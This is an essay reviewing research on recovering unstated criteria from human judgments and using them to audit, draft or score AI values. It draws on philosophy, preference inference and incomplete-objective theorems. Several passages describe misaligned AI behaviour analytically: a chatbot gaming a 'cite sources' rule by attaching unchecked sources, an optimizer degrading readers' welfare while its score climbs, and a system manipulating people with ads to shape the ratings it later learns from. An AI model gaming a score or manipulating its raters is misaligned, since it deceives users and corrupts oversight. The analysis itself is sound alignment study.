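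The second possibility, that the gap reflects the limits of the model applying the criteria rather than the limits of language, is realistic. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one language model can convey a concept to another. One model labels texts according to an instruction, such as to mark whether a joke ends with a surprise. The other sees only the labeled texts and tries to write an instruction that would produce the same labels. The researchers then check whether the two instructions produce the same labels on new texts. For 65 of 1,270 concepts, including "comic voice," they project that even much stronger models would not succeed. Yet people agreed moderately or well about 76 percent of these concepts. A criterion that one editor could explain to another may therefore be useless to a language model.

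*Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports the opposite result for preference data: explicit rubrics matched or beat fully trained reward models while using far less data. The findings may not conflict. Clifford and colleagues found that a language model can use its own preferences to fill in what a list of principles leaves out. Spangher and colleagues had each criterion scored separately and then combined the scores, which leaves a model less room to do this. How well rubrics compare also depends on how good the trained reward model is.

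Any gap is measured against the full model, which doesn't capture everything people respond to. Its AUC for paper acceptance was 0.777, whereas the average recommendation of a random half of each paper's reviewers predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881. (Those recommendations also influenced the decision, so the comparison favors the reviewers.) The full model also improves with more data, so the gap can grow even if people's standards stay the same. Its AUC for predicting which answers won bounties on two question-and-answer sites rose by about 0.03 each time the training data doubled.

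Even the part of the gap that comes from the judges may not be a norm. Nobody asked the voters for their reasons, but readers may upvote a story because it resembles one that was popular last week, and few would defend that as a reason.

### Judgment that rules may not capture

The idea that rules can't fully capture good judgment has a long history in moral philosophy. John McDowell compared moral judgment to perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that, for McDowell, a good person knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way," not by applying universal principles. He also argued that evaluative concepts may be shapeless, meaning that the acts we call courageous, for example, might have nothing in common that a person could describe without using an evaluative concept.

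Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view called moral particularism. It relies on holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration can count in favor of an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason if the remark would also hurt someone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Dancy writes that moral principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. A particularist about fiction could likewise say that dialogue improves one story and ruins another, and that no list of conditions will ever fully specify when it does either.

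Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, reply that holism doesn't rule out a code, because the code can include the exceptions. If a finite number of considerations matter, and a finite number of circumstances cancel or strengthen them in regular ways, someone could in principle write them all down, though the list might be very long. Some generalists add that a wise person couldn't judge new cases reliably unless there were such patterns to grasp. Critics answer that people acquire reliable knowledge in other areas without principles, and that even wise judges may fail in completely unfamiliar situations.

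Judging at a glance doesn't refute the generalist either, since people can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar follows rules. The failure to find a rule so far doesn't refute the generalist, because someone who knew which cases fall under a concept might later discover what they have in common.

### Knowledge that belongs to a group

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which differ in why they stay unstated. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, according to Chicago Reference's description of Collins's book on the subject. Somatic tacit knowledge consists of bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is located in society rather than in any one person, and individuals draw on it by belonging to the group, as Taber (2013)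 explains in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*. A group may keep changing what counts as doing something well, so a written rule would soon be out of date. One of Collins's examples is writing a genuine love letter.

Spangher and colleagues found that gaps tend to be larger when more people take part in a judgment, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. They see this as some support for collective tacit knowledge, but they concede in an appendix that it largely restates the difference between votes and expert selections. In community tasks, the number of people who upvote or cite a text is also the outcome the models predict. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins infers facts about collectives from evidence that is only about social interaction. The same objection applies here. A vote total can be hard to put into words because it mixes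 the tastes of many people, each of whom could explain their own vote.

### Why the gap cannot decide between these views

A large gap is consistent with each view. McDowell, Dancy and Collins would all expect one. A generalist can say that the missing criteria are relational in Collins's sense, meaning that they could be stated but nobody has yet made the effort. The criteria from other discovery methods, which raised the AUC for stories by 0.038, were of this kind. But finding some missing criteria doesn't show that the rest can be found.

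Even if stated criteria matched the full model on every task, that wouldn't settle the matter. A language model would still have to decide whether a story has "no stumbles read aloud," which takes an ear for prose. McDowell could reply that the model applying the criteria still relied on the perception he had in mind, and that the written list only directed it.

A full model that predicted every judgment perfectly would be no better as evidence for generalism. Its accuracy would show that a finite set of numbers can reproduce people's verdicts, but not that anyone has found what a generalist needs, a rule that explains why one story is better than another. Philosophers on both sides already accept that moral verdicts depend on the other facts of a case, and that a complete table could in theory match each set of facts to its verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they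 generally agree not to call such a table a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. The same goes for the billions of weights in a language model.

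## Using recovered criteria to specify values

An incomplete list of criteria can still be useful, but how much it can safely leave out depends on its purpose. People can use it to audit judgments, draft principles for others to accept or reject, or score an AI system's behavior automatically.

### Auditing, drafting and scoring

Suppose researchers study raters' choices between chatbot answers and derive the rule "prefer the answer that cites sources." The raters care about accuracy. In this data, 80 percent of the answers with sources are accurate, compared with 50 percent of the others, so the rule is a proxy for accuracy.

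The rule is a sound finding for an auditor, since a model trained on the choices could learn the pattern. The auditor may still have to decide whether the pattern is a fault, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed votes against refusals.

People drafting a list of principles must understand a recovered rule and be free to reject it. Many would probably accept a rule that favors citing sources, because sources let readers check an answer. Their acceptance wouldn't show that the rule had guided the raters, but the list can include a good rule that nobody followed before. For this purpose, where the rule came from matters less than whether people have thought it through.

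Scoring demands much more of a rule, which has to pick out good answers without a person checking, even when a chatbot wrote them to score well. If the rule rewards citing sources, a chatbot trained on it can attach sources to every answer without consulting any of them. If 60 percent of its answers are accurate, then 60 percent of its answers with sources are too, and the rule no longer helps to find the accurate ones. The score also depends on the model that applies the rule.

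Goldfarb and colleagues use automated judges that apply standards drawn from expert interviews. They keep the test questions secret so that developers can't tune their systems to them. But they publish the standards, so a developer could still train a chatbot to meet those standards and neglect whatever the standards leave out.

### One record of choices, four explanations

A system meant to serve people's values must also separate those values from people's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observing behavior is not enough to do this. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which contains all the person's biases and turns those values into actions, which are all an observer sees.

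Suppose a magazine editor picks a careful article over a sensational one every Monday morning and does the opposite every Friday evening. The natural explanation is that the editor values careful work but gets tired. The table compares this explanation with three others.

| Explanation | Monday values (careful, sensational) | Friday values (careful, sensational) | How the editor chooses | What would serve the editor |
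|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Picks the better article, except on Fridays | Careful on both days |
| Rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always picks the better article | Careful on Monday, sensational on Friday |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always picks the worse article | Sensational on Monday, careful on Friday |
| No values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Nothing in particular |

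All four explanations predict the same choices, so observing more choices on Mondays and Fridays will never show which one is correct. But an assistant acting on the anti-rational explanation would do the opposite of one acting on the rational explanation.

The same problem arises when distinguishing a tacit norm from an influence that judges don't endorse. If judges release well-groomed defendants more often, they may value grooming or they may be misjudging risk. A perfect imitation model would make the same predictions in both cases.

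The simplest explanation may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation, including the true one, can generate the person's choices, so a program for the choices alone need hardly be longer than a program for the explanation. A few extra lines, such as "give the value 1 to whatever the person does," can turn the program for the choices into one of the three odd explanations, so these are always close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing also takes only a few lines. The tired editor's choices can therefore be explained about as simply by supposing that the editor prefers sensational articles and picks the less preferred article every day except Friday.

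Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake. This argument is weaker because it shows only that a sensible explanation is complex, not that some shorter program would generate the same behavior. Physicists have searched for the laws of nature for centuries, but that doesn't suggest the laws are more complex than a list of everything that has ever happened. The mirror-image problem would remain even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, because its opposite would be only slightly more complex and no amount of observed behavior could widen the difference.

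### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions," which do not come from observation alone, and that a machine would need such assumptions too.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two methods of inferring an agent's values. Both assumed that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also assumed that the researchers knew the agent's values in some tasks, and the other that the agent was close to rational. The simulated agents moved around small grids with good and bad squares, and many had a built-in bias such as shortsightedness or overconfidence. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the maximum reward someone could earn by acting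 on the inferred values.

The inferred values earned an average of 89.5 percent of the possible reward when some of the values were known, and 86.4 percent when the agents were assumed to be near-rational. Training the same kind of model to treat every agent as perfectly rational gave 67.0 percent. Predictive accuracy did not reveal whether the inferred values were useful when a variant of the near-rational method was tested on a perfectly rational agent. With the near-rationality assumption, the variant predicted 62.8 percent of the agent's moves in new grids, and its inferred values earned 86.2 percent of the possible reward. Without the assumption, it predicted 63.0 percent of the moves, but its inferred values earned −4.2 percent. The assumption worked well partly because most of the simulated agents were close to rational.

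Economists use similar assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server in a game, who presumably receives a value of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. With these values fixed, researchers can infer what the server believes about the likely results of each action.

A known bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, but an overoptimistic person heads for the one they want more, which reveals their preference.

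Researchers can also intervene instead of just watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees only the choices. A user who notices only half of the successes behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed half as often, so the observer can't tell the two apart. Confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict their expectations, is easier to detect. If the observer makes a favored option fail repeatedly, a strongly biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. This test doesn't detect a user who overlooks successes, because that user sees failures the same way anyone else does.

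Response times also provide some information about preferences. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds on the idea that people gather evidence for each option until they reach a threshold, and reports that response times improved predictions in an experiment about choices over time. However, a quick choice could mean that a rational person strongly likes the chosen option or that an anti-rational person strongly dislikes it, so inferring preferences from response times also requires an assumption about how people choose.

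*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records must fail at least half the time in one of them. More records of the same kind don't help, but a reliable statement from the person can. Asking editors whether they stand by their Friday choices is one way to get such a statement, assuming their answers reveal what they value better than the choices did.

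### When a fixed list leaves something out

Even a correct list of values can do harm if it is incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the objectives given to AI systems with business contracts, which routinely leave things out because covering everything is impossible or too expensive. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when omissions from an AI system's objective make people worse off.

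In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources eventually force trade-offs. A machine keeps improving an objective that covers only some of the attributes. However people choose that objective, the machine will eventually push their welfare below any given level if two conditions hold:

- Whatever level of welfare people set as a minimum, the possible states of the world that meet it lie within fixed bounds. Changing any attribute too far, in either direction, leads to something impossible or unacceptable.
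- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to bring welfare below that level.

Suppose magazine readers value liveliness and accuracy, but a writing program is trained only to make articles livelier. Readers value a unit of liveliness at 4 and a unit of accuracy at 1. The first unit of added liveliness reduces accuracy by one unit, the second by two more, the third by three more, and so on.

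| Liveliness gained | Accuracy lost | Net change for readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 − 1 = +3 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 − 10 = +6 |
| 7 | 28 | 28 − 28 = 0 |
| 10 | 55 | 40 − 55 = −15 |
| 20 | 210 | 80 − 210 = −130 |

Readers gain at first, but they have lost those gains by the seventh unit of liveliness and do worse with each unit after that, while the program's score keeps rising. This harm requires both that accuracy can keep falling and that each added unit of liveliness reduces it by more than the last. If accuracy could fall by only 10 units, the program would have to stop with readers 6 ahead. If each unit of liveliness always reduced accuracy by one unit, readers would gain 3 every time and never be harmed.

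The theorem assumes that the machine optimizes its objective fully, and it doesn't show how soon the losses begin. Slightly optimizing a decent list of criteria may therefore do good. But recovered criteria can easily miss something that people value if it hardly varied in the record. If every article the editors saw was accurate, accuracy could not help predict which ones they accepted, and no method would recover a rule about it. The articulability gap wouldn't reveal the omission either, since it reflects only what affected the recorded judgments.

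Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider remedies. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, improving the objective improves people's welfare, but it is hard to do this for attributes that nobody has listed. People can also revise the objective regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between revisions. In the example, someone would notice the errors after about four units and add accuracy to the objective. If the machine might waste resources in the worst possible way, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

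### Reading a model instead of deploying it

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes microscope AI, in which researchers train a model only to predict data, check that it is not pursuing goals of its own, and then study what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make their own decisions and never let the model act, so researchers don't have to give a system an objective based on what they recovered.

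*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives several examples, including chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to top grandmasters. It also lists Ludwig and Mullainathan's study as a way "to reveal how facial features affect judgments." That overstates the result, since the network alone could identify only features that predict judges' decisions.

The proposal assumes that researchers can interpret the model faithfully and fairly completely. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate why this is difficult with an example in which Alice has an excellent poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her action is the same either way, but her decision procedure would differ, since it would estimate her chances from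 the cards in the first case and from Bob's behavior in the second. Researchers could easily see which procedure she used only if its steps had correct labels, such as "probability of winning", and neither brains nor neural networks come with such labels.

An imitation model poses another problem, because it contains a way to predict what Alice does, not the procedure she uses. It may predict her call without representing her values and her mistakes separately. Even a complete interpretation of the model might therefore not show whether she wanted to win.

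Microscope AI still suits auditing and drafting, where people examine each finding before acting on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that few scientists can do this yet, because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretation and the subject itself. If researchers turn the findings into an automatic score, they lose the protection human review was meant to provide.

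### Asking people directly

Anthropic's Constitutional AI training method doesn't need recovered criteria, because people write its principles. As Clifford and colleagues mention, Huang and colleagues later extended the method so the public could help write them. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting set.

Asking people has the advantage that any principle they vote for is one they say they accept. But people may vote for "be helpful" without agreeing on what it requires in a particular case, and they can't propose a standard they have never managed to put into words. Recorded choices, by contrast, concern particular cases and can reflect tacit standards, but they also reflect influences that people would reject.

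Both kinds of evidence depend on how researchers ask their questions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher rating. In others, people reacted differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate." Survey answers also change a great deal when "I don't know" is an option. A public vote on principles could therefore record opinions participants formed on the spot.

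Deliberation is meant to make people's answers depend less on the wording of a question. Participants learn about an issue, hear objections and discuss cases before they decide. They can also change their minds for reasons, which a record of past choices can't show. But after deliberating, participants may no longer think like the public they represent, and the organizers influence the result through the material and cases they select. Recovered criteria could help participants deliberate. They might see that an imitation model predicts people will excuse a child but not an adult for crossing illegally, look at examples, and decide whether they want that distinction.

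The leading developers still seem to write the documents that specify their models' values mainly by hand. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution the company published for its Claude models in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. It explains the reasons behind the behavior Anthropic wants and leaves much of the weighing of competing considerations to the model, but also contains a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's staff write the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority.

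Judgments about particular cases have played a supporting role in specifying values. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank possible answers to contested requests, compared their rankings with what the Model Spec would favor, and revised some passages where the two disagreed. This was a form of drafting in which the rankings showed where the document might be wrong, but OpenAI, rather than the participants, decided what to change.

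### Whose judgments, and for how long

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that crowds can't judge difficult answers about medicine or geopolitics and that companies shouldn't grade their own products, so independent experts should set the standards. They cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and experts get enough practice with feedback. That is a good argument for letting doctors judge whether an answer recognizes an emergency. The argument is much weaker for political neutrality, one of the first standards the team developed, because no later event shows an expert whether an answer was neutral. Medical knowledge also doesn't settle how much a patient should value a longer life over a more comfortable one.

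Letting everyone's judgments count equally is more democratic, but it also requires decisions. A rater who didn't understand the question counts as much as one who did, and a majority can outvote the people a rule affects most. Removing inconsistent raters can change majority verdicts, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. Developers can defend such choices more easily if they publish them along with the results that other reasonable rules would have produced.

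Written principles can also become outdated as norms change. A rule distilled from ten years of editors' decisions may reflect a preference that the current editors have dropped. A reward model trained on the same decisions would have the same problem, and a written rule is easier to correct. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is another reason to revise a list of principles regularly, since important omissions may become apparent only after a system has begun to optimize for what is on the list.

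Revising the criteria can go wrong if the system has already influenced the people whose judgments will guide the revision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a system shows people manipulative ads, observes them buying the products, and infers that they really like those products. Similarly, readers who have seen only lively, inaccurate articles for years may come to rate them highly. Developers who update a list of criteria from new ratings should therefore also collect judgments from people who have had little contact with the system.

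Extraction may also make a bias look legitimate. "Prefers well-groomed defendants" sounds like a standard, and an official who reads that a model found it in thousands of decisions may take it for accumulated wisdom. But the bias was in the judges' decisions before anyone extracted it, and nobody could challenge it without a description. It matters a lot whether the pattern is used in an audit, where it changes nothing until someone decides what to do about it, or in an automatic score, where it affects every case until someone objects. The people disadvantaged by such a score may never learn that the pattern exists.
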